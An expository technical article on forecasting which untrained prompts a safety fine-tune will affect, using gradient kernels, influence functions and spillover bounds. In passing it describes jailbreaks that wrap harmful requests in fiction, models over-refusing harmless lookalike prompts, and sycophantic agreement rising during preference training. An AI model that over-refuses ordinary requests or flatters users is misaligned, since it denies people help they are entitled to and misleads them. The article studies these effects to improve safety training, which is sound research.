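# Predicting which untrained prompts a safety fine-tune will reach using kernel approximations

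## Safety fine-tuning and the problem of forecasting its reach

A safety fine-tune is further training meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests or answer honestly. It typically covers a few hundred to a few thousand prompts, but it also changes the model's answers to some of the many other prompts that users send. The fine-tune's reach is the set of untrained prompts on which the answers change in the trained direction. Spillover is any change, welcome or not, on prompts or traits that the developers did not target.

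Forecasting a safety fine-tune's reach means predicting, before training, which prompts it will affect. Several research groups have tried to do this with gradients computed from the model before fine-tuning. Their approximations are based on kernels, functions that measure how strongly two inputs are coupled.

### Training pairs and training methods

Refusal training pairs a harmful prompt with an answer that declines it. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) paired the instruction "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house" with an apology, a statement that the model cannot help anyone break the law, and an offer to help with something legal. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 such pairs into 20,000 ordinary instructions. Between 500 and 1,000 pairs were enough to make the models substantially less harmful.

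Honesty training pairs a prompt with an answer that is true or that admits ignorance or error. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines about 250 questions with a false premise in the training data of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the trained answer begins by saying that he did not. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-tuning, a method that pairs questions the model gets wrong with "I don't know". *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) uses 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions. In half of the conversations, the model first gives a wrong answer and then admits it when the user asks.

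Developers have three usual methods for training on such material, and the differences matter because a forecast has to model the training that will actually take place. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as a per-token update: the model learns to imitate a given answer piece by piece. Preference training works on whole answers. It takes a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the other; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common version. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. For refusals the rule can simply check whether an answer is harmful, as in one of the set-ups that Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal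 Triggers*, tested. (Lambert counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as preference training, since its ratings derive from human comparisons.)

Many developers run all three in sequence, and spillover can enter at any stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in OLMo 3, another open model, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during the DPO stage. The wording of the trained answers also matters, and a forecast that compares only prompts would miss its effect. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), using human-written refusals that the model itself would have been unlikely to produce as the preferred answers in DPO inflated its refusal rate, while using refusals the model had generated did not.

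### Four kinds of untrained prompt

Harmless lookalikes are safe prompts that share words or sentence patterns with harmful requests. Lu, Xu and colleagues (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026) give the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary computing question. Refusing such a prompt is called over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues had already found that the model trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of 50 such prompts.

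Rewordings keep the harmful request but change its phrasing, and even a slight change can matter. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a safety-trained model answers a request it would otherwise refuse, for instance by making the request part of a fictional story. Translations put the request into another language.

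A developer wants refusals to spread to rewordings, jailbreaks and translations of harmful prompts, but not to harmless prompts that resemble them. Honesty training can also spread too far or not far enough. After training on 250 false-premise questions, Tülu 3 also treats Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod as a false premise. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to answer "I don't know", with an instruction to do so in half of the training prompts. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

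*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) derives all four kinds from common sources and combines them in one dataset. A language model takes a harmful English prompt and replaces the words that make it harmful with labelled gaps. Filling the gaps with harmful words restores the original intent, while filling them with benign words gives a lookalike that is otherwise worded the same. The pipeline also translates each template, writes two paraphrases of it, and places some of the finished prompts inside known jailbreak wrappers. Other models check the results. Safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed a sample and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, so some apparent over-refusals may be reasonable.

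Forecasts are useful because simple rules fail. In the same work, the English results could not have been used to predict how models would respond to translated requests. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of 200 harmful requests in English but with 13.7% of the translated versions, while Llama-3.3-70B complied with 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation.

Murray and colleagues observe that model providers tend to see the full range of such failures only after release, as users' varied requests accumulate. With a forecast, providers could repair the training data before release, and a well-targeted repair can be small. On one Llama 3 model, Xue and colleagues replaced some 22,000 ordinary instructions in the training mix with 248 harmless prompts built to resemble the harmful ones. Refusals of grade-school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%, but more attacks succeeded (8% on one benchmark,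 up from 1%).

Training the model and testing it is often the sensible choice for a small fine-tune. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared its prediction method with actual training on a 14-billion-parameter model. In one case, prediction took about 450 seconds and training took 2,519, a difference of some 35 minutes. Prediction saves more time when training runs are long or there are many candidate datasets. But the better reason to use gradient methods is probably that their forecasts are sums over training examples, so a developer can see which examples push the model towards refusing a given prompt. Finding this out by retraining takes a separate run for every example removed.

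### Why gradients might work, and why they might not

A language model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a prompt, it computes vectors of intermediate values, called activations, layer by layer, and uses the last of them to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. For each training pair, training computes a gradient, which measures how quickly the error on the trained answer would rise or fall with a small change in each parameter. It then changes all the parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest.

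Gradients can also be computed for prompts the model was not trained on. The refusal margin of the Python question is the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant answer, and its gradient is the parameter change that would most quickly push the model towards refusing. If the training step on the house-breaking request points in a similar direction to this gradient, it also makes a refusal of the Python question more likely. To a first approximation, the step has no effect on the margin if the two are at right angles. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) measures this kind of overlap between the output gradients of two inputs, and influence functions combine gradients with information about the curvature of the error.

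All of this is available before training, but it describes a very small step from the starting point. A real fine-tune takes many steps, and the starting gradients describe the later steps only if the gradients stay roughly the same, which depends largely on how the activations change.

The simplest case is a fine-tune that trains only the model's last layer. Jin and Ren (2024) point out in *What Will My Model Forget?* that the gradient on a prompt is then essentially the activation entering that layer. Because the earlier layers don't change, neither do the activations or the overlap between any two prompts. When training also adjusts earlier layers, the activations can change. If a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person start with nearly identical activations, and training drives them apart, the overlap measured at the start will overstate how far refusals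 spread to the computing question.

In the kernel regime, also called lazy training, the eNTK stays nearly fixed during training, whereas feature learning changes the model's internal representations and the eNTK with them. Which of these describes a given safety fine-tune has to be tested. Lu and colleagues tracked the average overlap between harmful prompts and lookalikes during refusal training and found it fairly steady. This is encouraging, but they used only 25 prompts of each kind, and the average can stay steady even if the overlap shifts a lot for individual prompts. Developers would want a fine-tune to give the model a better internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but that may be the hardest kind of fine-tune to forecast from the starting gradients.

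### What counts as a forecast

Jin and Ren studied the forecasting problem for individual examples. They corrected a language model's mistakes one at a time and tried to predict which previously correct answers each correction would make wrong. In one case, fixing a multiple-choice question about research methods reversed the model's answer on whether two questions about losing weight were duplicates. A person comparing the texts would be unlikely to predict this. Their test had most of the features needed to forecast the reach of a safety fine-tune.

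A forecast may use only what is available before the training run: the starting model, the training data, the planned settings and the untrained prompts. Researchers can still test a method on a fine-tune that finished years ago, provided that they do not adjust the method to fit the outcome. Jin and Ren, for example, fitted their forecasting models on one set of corrections and scored them on another.

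The forecast must also be specific to each prompt, because an average can be accurate even when the predictions for individual prompts are wrong. Neuwinger and colleagues compared harmful prompts that contained generic terms with otherwise identical versions that named local groups or events. The two versions got past the models' refusals about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that succeeded in at least one version succeeded in both.

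High gradient overlap between two prompts is a reason to expect training on one to affect the other, but only training the model and reading its answers can confirm it. *From Data to Behavior* makes this comparison, and some of its predictions were far off. Wang and colleagues average the activations that a training set produces, add the average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and treat the altered answers as a prediction. They tried this on innocuous-looking datasets that shift a model's preferences. One dataset raised a model's rate of naming the panda as its favourite animal from 13% to 30%, and the method predicted 26%. For Ronald Reagan as favourite leader, the rate rose from 9% to 98%, but the method predicted 22%. For New York as favourite place, the rate fell from 76% to 3%, but the method predicted a rise to 83%. Wang and colleagues also tried a range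 of strengths for the added signal and took the best result as the prediction. If "best" meant closest to the trained model, they used the outcome to choose the prediction. The method also predicts the effect of a whole dataset on a group of questions, so it does not yet address single prompts.

Finally, the forecast has to beat simple baselines that take little compute. The most obvious is text similarity, which predicts that the response to a prompt will change if the prompt reads like the training prompts. Similarity between activations takes only slightly more compute, and Xue and colleagues found that the harmless prompts a model refused after safety training were closer, by this measure, to the training prompts with their harmful content removed. Jin and Ren used a baseline that ignores the new training example and predicts that whatever changed often in earlier updates will change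 again. The equivalent for a safety fine-tune is to predict refusals on prompts the model was already close to refusing, since almost any refusal training may make it refuse them. A gradient method adds little if it identifies only those prompts.

Explaining a result afterwards is a different task from forecasting it. Murray and colleagues' tool TURF starts from a bad answer, retrieves the 1,000 training responses most like it in the relevant respect, and counts which features their prompts share. It traced Tülu 3's tendency to answer formally worded questions with computer code to coding datasets full of formal vocabulary. Similarly, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) traces a model's refusals to single training examples. Such work can find real causes, and Murray and colleagues confirmed one by retraining with different amounts of the suspect data. But an investigator who already has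 the bad answer can search thousands of features for one that fits it, while a forecaster must predict which prompts will get changed answers, and which won't, before seeing any of those answers.

### Three yardsticks

Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, here the ranking of prompts by forecast change and their ranking by measured change. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. For comparison, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to predict how training one trait would shift others, without access to the results. Its best forecasts reached a correlation of about 0.35, which indicates a real but weak relationship.

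ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a prompt flips from answer to refusal. It is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that flipped had a higher forecast score than a randomly chosen one that did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. ROC-AUC does not reflect how rare flips are. If 100 prompts in 10,000 flip, catching 80 of them with a forecast whose ROC-AUC is 0.9 might mean also flagging some 1,600 unaffected prompts.

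R-squared measures how well the forecast predicts the size of the changes. It is 1 minus the sum of squared forecast errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the measured values from their mean. A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting the mean for every prompt scores 0. A forecast with larger squared errors than the mean prediction scores below zero, even if it ranks the prompts perfectly. For example, if three refusal margins rise by 2, 4 and 6 and the forecast was 1, 2 and 3, the Spearman correlation is 1 and R-squared is −0.75. Some papers use "R-squared" for the square of the ordinary correlation, which cannot be negative and does not penalize errors of scale. A forecast that only ranks well is enough for a developer choosing which prompts to inspect first. Predicting whether a particular prompt will cross the line into refusal also requires the size of the change and the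 prompt's starting margin.

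## How gradients are turned into a forecast for an untrained prompt

To forecast how far a refusal margin will move, a developer needs a formula that links the training pair to the untrained prompt. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives one for a single training step, assuming little more than that the step is small. Adding up the steps gives a forecast for a whole fine-tune, but this requires much stronger assumptions.

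### One training step

Suppose a model takes one gradient step on a prompt x with the trained answer y, and a developer wants to know how that step changes the model's output on another prompt x′. For simplicity, assume each answer is a single token (a word or word fragment). For each prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores are called logits, z(x). The softmax function converts them into probabilities, π(x), by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

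Let J(x) be the table of gradients of all the logits on x, with one row per token and one column per parameter. Let G(x, y) be the gradient of the training error with respect to the logits. By the chain rule, a step with learning rate η changes the parameters by

Δθ = −η J(x)ᵀ G(x, y)

This change in the parameters moves the logits on the other prompt by approximately

Δz(x′) ≈ J(x′) Δθ = −η J(x′) J(x)ᵀ G(x, y)

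The product J(x′) J(x)ᵀ is the eNTK, K(x′, x). A last factor, A(x′), converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, which gives Ren and Sutherland's result:

Δ log π(x′) = −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y) + an error of order η²

The error comes from treating the model as linear over each step. Halving the learning rate cuts the error per step to about a quarter.

G, often called the residual, measures how much the model still has to learn from the training pair. With cross-entropy loss, it is the model's vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the trained token's entry. If the trained token is a refusal token and the model gives it a 2% probability, its entry is −0.98 and the training step is large. At 95%, the entry is −0.05, and further training on the pair has little effect on the model's output for any prompt.

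The matrix K relates a training step on prompt x to its effect on another prompt x′. It has a row and a column for every token, and the entry in the refusal token's row and column measures how much raising the refusal logit on x also raises it on x′. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 also makes the answer "4" more likely for images of a 9, which look similar, and barely affects images that look different.

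Researchers often reduce K to a single number, its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Lu and colleagues do this for refusals and treat the change in refusal probability as proportional to the norm. But a norm has no sign, so a high value means that two prompts are coupled but doesn't indicate the direction of the effect. For example, Ren and Sutherland found that training on ordinary sentences had a strong effect on scrambled sequences of words, making them less likely.

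The factor A accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. A token's log-probability rises only if its logit rises by more than the average change across all logits, weighted by each token's current probability. For a refusal margin between two single tokens, A drops out because the same average is subtracted from both log-probabilities and cancels in their difference.

Ren and Sutherland treat each token of an answer as a separate prediction, made from the prompt plus the answer so far, and sum over the tokens of the trained answer. K then compares whole prompt-and-answer pairs, so the wording of the trained refusals affects the forecast. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, an answer trained on one prompt also became steadily more likely on other training prompts, where it made no sense. Answers that ChatGPT had written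 were closely coupled with each other regardless of their meaning. Refusal data may be an extreme case of both effects, since hundreds of harmful prompts can share almost the same refusal, often written by one model.

Multiplying the three factors out leaves a plain inner product of two gradients. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, give both versions for the average log-probability per token in models that handle images and text. For the refusal margin m, the short version is

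Δm(x′) ≈ −η ∇m(x′) · ∇L(x, y)

where L is the training error. It needs only one gradient per prompt, instead of one for every token in the vocabulary.

### From one step to a whole fine-tune

Now let the training set contain prompts x₁ to xₙ, and give each a target margin tᵢ. Suppose that training minimizes half the squared distance between each margin and its target. Because the margin is a single number, so is the kernel: K(x′, xᵢ) is the inner product of the margin's gradients on the two prompts. One small step on the whole set changes the margin on x′ by

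η × the sum over i of K(x′, xᵢ) (tᵢ − m(xᵢ))

If K stays fixed, the steps are easy to add up. Each training prompt contributes its kernel value times a weight wᵢ, which is the learning rate times the sum of that prompt's residuals over the whole run. The weights follow from the end point. Once training has brought every margin to its target, the total change on each training prompt must equal the distance it had to travel, so K(X, X) w = t − m₀(X), where X stands for all the training prompts and m₀ for the starting margins. The forecast is therefore

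m(x′) = m₀(x′) + K(x′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (t − m₀(X))

This is kernel regression. It gives the end of training directly, with no need to simulate the steps.

The main practical advantage of the kernel approximation is that the kernel does not depend on which examples are in the training set. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses this to score training examples for text classifiers. Its method, FreeShap, averages the effect of adding an example over many subsets of the data, which would normally require fine-tuning a model on each subset. FreeShap instead computes the kernel once for the full set and picks out the rows and columns that each subset needs. (This version predicts the class labels directly and has no starting-output term.) A developer choosing among several mixes of refusal data could also compute the kernel once and reuse it for each mix.

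Kernel regression assumes a fixed kernel (which later tests examine), plain gradient descent, and training that runs until the model reaches finite targets. Language models normally train on log-probability instead of squared error. The log-probability loss has no finite target, so training keeps raising the refusal margin, ever more slowly, and the forecaster has to guess where the margins will be when training stops. If the guess is wrong by the same factor for all harmful prompts, and the ordinary prompts start at their targets, every forecast change is wrong by that factor too. This lowers R-squared but doesn't change the ranking of the changes.

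### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer trains on two prompts. Prompt A is harmful and has a starting refusal margin of −2 and a target of +3. Prompt B is an ordinary instruction that the model should keep answering, so its target is the same as its starting margin, −3. Each prompt has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.2 with the other.

The weights must satisfy two equations:

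w(A) + 0.2 w(B) = 5
0.2 w(A) + w(B) = 0

The solution is w(A) = 5.21 and w(B) = −1.04. B's margin starts at its target, so B contributes nothing at the first step. Training on A soon starts to raise that margin, and B's weight is negative because training on B then counteracts the rise.

The developer then applies these weights to three untrained prompts: a paraphrase of A (prompt C), a harmless lookalike (D) and a translation (E). The table gives the chance of refusal as 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. This formula assumes that the model can give only the refusal or the compliant answer.

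| Untrained prompt | Kernel with A | Kernel with B | Margin before | Push from A | Push from B | Margin after | Refusal chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, paraphrase | 0.8 | 0.2 | −2 | +4.17 | −0.21 | +1.96 | 12% → 88% |
| D, harmless lookalike | 0.5 | 0.4 | −3 | +2.60 | −0.42 | −0.81 | 5% → 31% |
| E, translation | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2 | +0.52 | −0.10 | −1.58 | 12% → 17% |
| E, with a changed kernel | 0.6 | 0.1 | −2 | +3.12 | −0.10 | +1.02 | 12% → 74% |

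The paraphrase changes from compliance to refusal, as the developer would want. The translation barely changes, so the fine-tune would not fix the problem in the other language. The model is still more likely to comply with the lookalike, D, than refuse it, but the chance of refusal is now about six times as high. The ordinary prompt B limits this increase a little. Without B, the weight on A would be exactly 5, D would end at −0.5, and its refusal chance would be 38%. B restrains D only because the two are coupled, and a training prompt with a kernel value above 0.4 with D would probably restrain it more. This may be why the small set of lookalikes in Xue and colleagues' repair worked so well.

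The last row shows how feature learning could change the forecast. Suppose training brings the model's internal representations of the English request and its translation closer together, raising the kernel value between A and E from 0.1 to 0.6. Using 0.6 for the whole run gives a margin of +1.02, which changes the forecast from compliance to refusal. If only this kernel value changes, and it rises steadily during training, the true margin lies between −1.58 and +1.02, because the kernel value is still low in the early steps. The developer can't tell from the starting model where in that range the margin will fall.

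### Influence functions

Influence functions address the same problem using a model that has already reached the minimum of its training error, rather than following the steps from the starting model. They estimate how that minimum would shift if one training example counted for slightly more. Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning in 2017, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes the one-step analysis as a local extension of theirs.

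At the minimum, the gradients of all the training examples cancel. Giving an example (x, y) a little extra weight ε upsets the balance, and the parameters move until it returns. How far they move depends on the curvature of the error, which the Hessian H, the table of its second derivatives, describes. To first order the shift is −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(x, y). Its effect on the margin of an untrained prompt, per unit of extra weight, is

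influence of x on x′ = −∇m(x′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, y)

The influence function formula multiplies the test gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training gradient. The inverse Hessian shrinks a training example's effect in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples constrain the parameters there. In flat directions, a single example can move the parameters a long way.

If the curvature is the same in every direction, H is a constant times the identity matrix, and the influence becomes a plain gradient product, with the inverse of that constant in place of the learning rate. Researchers often add a damping constant to the Hessian to keep the inverse stable, and the larger the constant, the closer the estimate comes to the plain product. A forecaster has to take both gradients from the starting model, since the trained one does not exist yet. The starting model is not at a minimum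 of the safety fine-tune's error, so the argument about restoring a balance does not strictly apply, which leaves only the one-step formula, with or without a correction for curvature. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids the Hessian by adding up gradient products at checkpoints saved during training, but a forecaster does not have those checkpoints.

The plain product leaves out the interaction between training examples. In the worked example, B's residual is zero at the start, so its gradient product with every other prompt is also zero. If the developer scales the product so that A reaches its target, the forecast for the lookalike D is −0.5, which leaves out B's restraining effect. Duplicates cause a similar error, because two identical copies of A in the training set double the sum of gradient products, whereas kernel regression splits the same total weight between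 them. The inverse Hessian accounts for these interactions as the inverse of the kernel matrix does, and the two calculations agree in a linear model with squared error.

Influence functions may also be narrower than a developer needs, because they estimate only the effect of removing one example while keeping all the others. Wang and colleagues note in their paper on FreeShap that these scores tend to be small and often change sign when the rest of the dataset changes. An example's score drops when the dataset contains a similar one. In a refusal dataset with 500 near-identical apologies, removing any one would do almost nothing, although together they make the model refuse.

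### The symmetry of the kernel

An inner product does not depend on the order of its terms, so if a margin's gradients on A and D have an inner product of 0.5, the coupling is 0.5 both from A to D and from D to A. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) derive from this symmetry that one small step on a first example should lower the training error on a second by as much as a step on the second lowers it on the first.

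For refusals, this implies a trade-off. If training a model to refuse a harmful request makes it more likely to refuse a harmless lookalike, then training it to answer the lookalike makes it more likely to answer the harmful request. The two effects are the same size if the training updates are equally strong. The repair by Xue and colleagues reduced over-refusal but let more attacks through, which is at least consistent with this pattern.

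The symmetry can be tested without computing gradients. Matelsky and colleagues fine-tuned models on single examples and found that the effects were roughly symmetric in a small image network but generally asymmetric in Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. Asymmetry may mean the kernel changed, but it can also have more ordinary causes.

One reason training A can affect D more than training D affects A is that the two residuals differ. Training A's margin from −2 to +3 changes it by 5 and raises D's margin by 2.5. Training D's margin from −3 to −4 changes it by −1 and lowers A's margin by 0.5. The first effect is five times the second, although the coupling is 0.5 both times. When Ren and Sutherland measured couplings between digits, the effects were not strictly symmetric, which they attributed to the A and G factors.

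The forecast also depends on the optimizer. Most fine-tunes use Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step, this amounts to keeping only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose a model with two parameters has a gradient of (4, 1) on one prompt and (1, 1) on another. With plain gradient descent, the product is 4 + 1 = 5 whichever prompt is trained on. With Adam's first step, training on the first prompt affects the second by 1 + 1 = 2, while training on the second affects the first by 4 + 1 = 5. Lu and colleagues trained with AdamW but computed the plain kernel, so their similarity values correspond to a somewhat different training run from the one they ran.

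Sampled text also breaks the symmetry. The trained answer is an input to the formula, but in reinforcement learning two prompts will generally produce different answers with different ratings, so the pushes are hard to match. The size and direction of each push are unknown until the model has generated an answer. Partly for this reason, Ren and Sutherland excluded standard reinforcement learning from human feedback from their 2024 analysis. Ren's thesis later extended the framework to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt.

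### Preference training and the squeezing effect

Supervised fine-tuning only trains the model to make answers more likely, while DPO also trains it to make the rejected answer less likely. Ren and Sutherland show that this can have effects a simple measure of similarity would not predict. Their formula for DPO has a kernel term for the preferred answer and another, with the opposite sign, for the rejected answer. Both terms shrink as the model learns to tell the two answers apart.

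When training pushes down a token's probability, softmax largely determines which other tokens gain. In a simple classifier with fixed features, a push of size s against one token lowers its logit by s times one minus its probability, and raises each other token's logit by s times that other token's probability. The logits of tokens that were already likely therefore rise most. Ren and Sutherland call the result the squeezing effect. For this classifier, they prove that the penalized token always loses probability and that the most likely of the remaining tokens always gains it. When the distribution has one high peak, nearly all the other tokens lose probability.

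If four possible next tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and training penalizes the last with a push of size 1, the probabilities become 95.7%, 2.8%, 1.3% and 0.2%. The penalized token could lose at most one percentage point, so most of the leading token's gain of almost six points came from the two tokens that training did not target. If the leading token begins a compliant answer and the second begins a refusal, penalizing an unlikely harmful answer makes refusal less likely.

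Ren and Sutherland observed the same pattern in language models. During eight epochs of DPO, the log-probability of the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63, while nearly all the other answers they tracked became less likely, eventually including the preferred ones. The effect was stronger after more supervised fine-tuning, which makes the distribution more peaked. It was weaker when they had also trained the model on the rejected answers before DPO, because DPO was then no longer lowering the probability of answers that were already very unlikely. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. Zhang and colleagues modify DPO to give rejected answers less weight when they are already improbable under the model.

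The proof covers a single push against one token, and in DPO the upward push on the preferred answer can offset it. At the first token of an answer, the model's predicted probabilities cancel exactly, because both answers follow the same prompt and the two terms therefore share a kernel. Only the difference between the two trained tokens remains. Squeezing can begin only after the two answers diverge. A forecast for DPO therefore needs the kernel for both answers, over more than their first tokens, and the model's current probabilities on the untrained prompt. Without these, a developer may expect more refusals on a prompt because it is very similar to the training prompts, when the model will instead do more of what it already tended to do.

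### Cost and shortcuts

The full kernel is too large to compute for a modern language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 7 billion parameters, J(x) has 350 trillion entries for each prompt. Ren and Sutherland did not compute the full kernel for their language models. They divided the observed change in log-probabilities by the sizes of A and G, which gives a lower bound on the size of K but requires the outcome of the training step.

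Working with the refusal margin alone reduces the number of gradients to one per prompt, each taking about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing 1,000 of them takes 14 terabytes. If the developer only wants the combined first-order effect of the dataset, they can add up the training gradients without storing each one, shift the model's parameters slightly along the total, and measure the margin on each untrained prompt before and after. This takes little compute or storage, but it doesn't allow kernel regression or show how much each training example contributes.

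Lu and colleagues use a similar trick to compute parts of K. They compute the gradient of one logit on the first prompt, move the parameters a small distance along it in both directions, and record how the logits on the second prompt differ between the two resulting settings. Each column of K takes one backward pass and two forward passes. Three other shortcuts limit the number of columns and the size of the gradients.

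They consider only the first token of the answer, citing earlier evidence that it largely determines whether a model refuses. But "I" can begin either "I cannot help with that" or "I can explain", and if a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its decision may not appear until hundreds of tokens later.

They also keep only the tokens with the highest logits on each prompt. This is risky for predicting over-refusal, because before the fine-tune a refusal token may well be outside the top group on a harmless prompt. The kernel would then omit the token whose rise the developer wants to predict.

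Finally, they restrict the gradients to a subset of the parameters, such as the last few layers and the output head, which converts the final activations into logits. The estimate then omits any coupling through the earlier layers. With the output layer alone, the method offers little beyond the activation-similarity baseline. In a LoRA fine-tune, however, only the small added matrices are trained, usually well under 1% of the model's parameters, and a kernel built from their gradients takes less compute and is more faithful. Lu and colleagues trained with LoRA but describe their kernel in terms of the last layers and the output head.

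Random projection keeps all the parameters but compresses the gradients. The developer multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which turns billions of numbers into perhaps 10,000, or about 20 kilobytes. The inner products of the compressed gradients match the originals on average. The typical error is the product of the two gradients' lengths divided by the square root of the number of compressed entries, so with 10,000 entries it is about 1% of that product. This error would hardly matter in the worked example, where all the kernel values are at least 0.1, but it would swamp a true value of 0.005. If most pairs of prompts are that weakly coupled, the compressed gradients can still identify the few strongly coupled pairs but can't reliably rank the rest.

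### From log-probabilities to refusals

Even a perfect forecast of the margin is not enough to predict refusals. The worked example allowed only one refusal and one compliant answer, but a real model can phrase either in countless ways. The margin also depends on the lengths of the texts being compared. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, a 20-token refusal totals −10 and a 300-token compliant answer totals −150, so the margin is +140 even if the model almost always complies. Comparing short openings of similar length, or averaging over tokens as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids most of this length effect.

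Lu and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases. The sum covers more than one wording, but it depends on which phrases are on the list. Their list includes "No," which can also begin a helpful answer. It also includes both "I'm not able" and a longer phrase that starts the same way, so the sum counts some probability twice.

Whether a change in refusal probability is visible in the answers also depends on how the model picks its tokens. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most likely one. The lookalike D, with a refusal chance of 31%, would get an answer every time, and the fine-tune would appear not to have affected it. If the model samples from its probabilities, about three in ten users would get a refusal. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Lu and colleagues found that the refusal probability on an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane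 forms reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of safety training, with no loss in the general quality of the answers. Their evaluations used greedy decoding, which would not reveal such a shift. A developer who checks a forecast of this kind of shift against greedy answers will count it as a false alarm, though refusals may appear as soon as someone rewords the prompt slightly or turns on sampling.

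The last step is to decide whether a given answer is a refusal, and different ways of judging this give different results. Lu and colleagues judged the same answers with a keyword filter, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. For one of the methods they compared, 78%, 74% or 90% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark received a proper answer, depending on the judge. That 16-percentage-point difference is larger than many of the effects a developer would want to forecast.

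## What has been proved about side effects of fine-tuning

Two theoretical results from 2026 cover fine-tuning beyond a single small step. The first is a lower bound on spillover, meaning how much training on a few examples must change a model's outputs on other inputs. The bound depends on the starting gradients. The second, the Alignment Instability Condition, describes how training can damage a model's refusals even when the starting gradients indicate no effect on them.

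### A lower bound on spillover

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) considers a model fine-tuned by gradient descent on m examples with squared error. Suppose the model's only output is the refusal margin, so each training prompt has one gradient. The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of parameter changes that are linear combinations of these m gradients, computed at the starting model. It has at most m dimensions, while the full parameter space has billions.

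Tangent-space overlap measures how strongly movement within this space affects a chosen evaluation population, such as harmless lookalikes. Let K be the average of ∇m(x) ∇m(x)ᵀ over that population. If the parameters move a distance of 1 in direction v, the mean squared change in the population's margins is about vᵀ K v. The overlap γ comes from the direction that affects the population least:

γ² = the smallest value of vᵀ K v over all v of length 1 in the tangent space

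If γ is above zero, the training examples cannot push the parameters in any direction that leaves the lookalikes alone. The theorem then gives

spillover ≥ c (γ ‖r‖ / σ)²

Spillover here means half the mean squared change in the population's outputs. The length of the vector of starting residuals, ‖r‖, measures the size of the edit. The largest singular value of the table of training gradients, σ, is the most the training margins can change in response to a parameter change of length 1. The constant c is the same for all models.

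For a linear model the proof is short. Every gradient descent step is a combination of the training gradients, so the total parameter change Δ lies in the tangent space. To fit the new targets, Δ must change the training outputs by ‖r‖, so its length must be at least ‖r‖/σ. Any parameter change in the tangent space that is at least this long changes the evaluation outputs by a mean square of at least γ²‖r‖²/σ². Spillover is half this mean square, so it is at least γ²‖r‖²/(2σ²).

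In the earlier worked example, the bound holds with equality if the developer trains only on the harmful prompt A and the lookalike D is the whole evaluation population. The tangent space is then a single line. A's gradient has length 1, and A's residual is 5. D has a kernel value of 0.5 with A, so γ is 0.5 and the bound is ½ × (0.5 × 5)² = 3.125. D's margin rises by 2.5, and half the square of that increase is also 3.125.

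### Parameter movement and dataset size

Developers often try to limit side effects by keeping the parameters close to their starting values, with a low learning rate, early stopping or a penalty on movement. The bound gives a reason this may not work. If every gradient were twice as long, training would need to move the parameters only half as far, but each unit of movement would have twice the effect on D, so the spillover would be the same. A penalty on movement can shorten the path but doesn't necessarily change the directions in which the training examples push the parameters.

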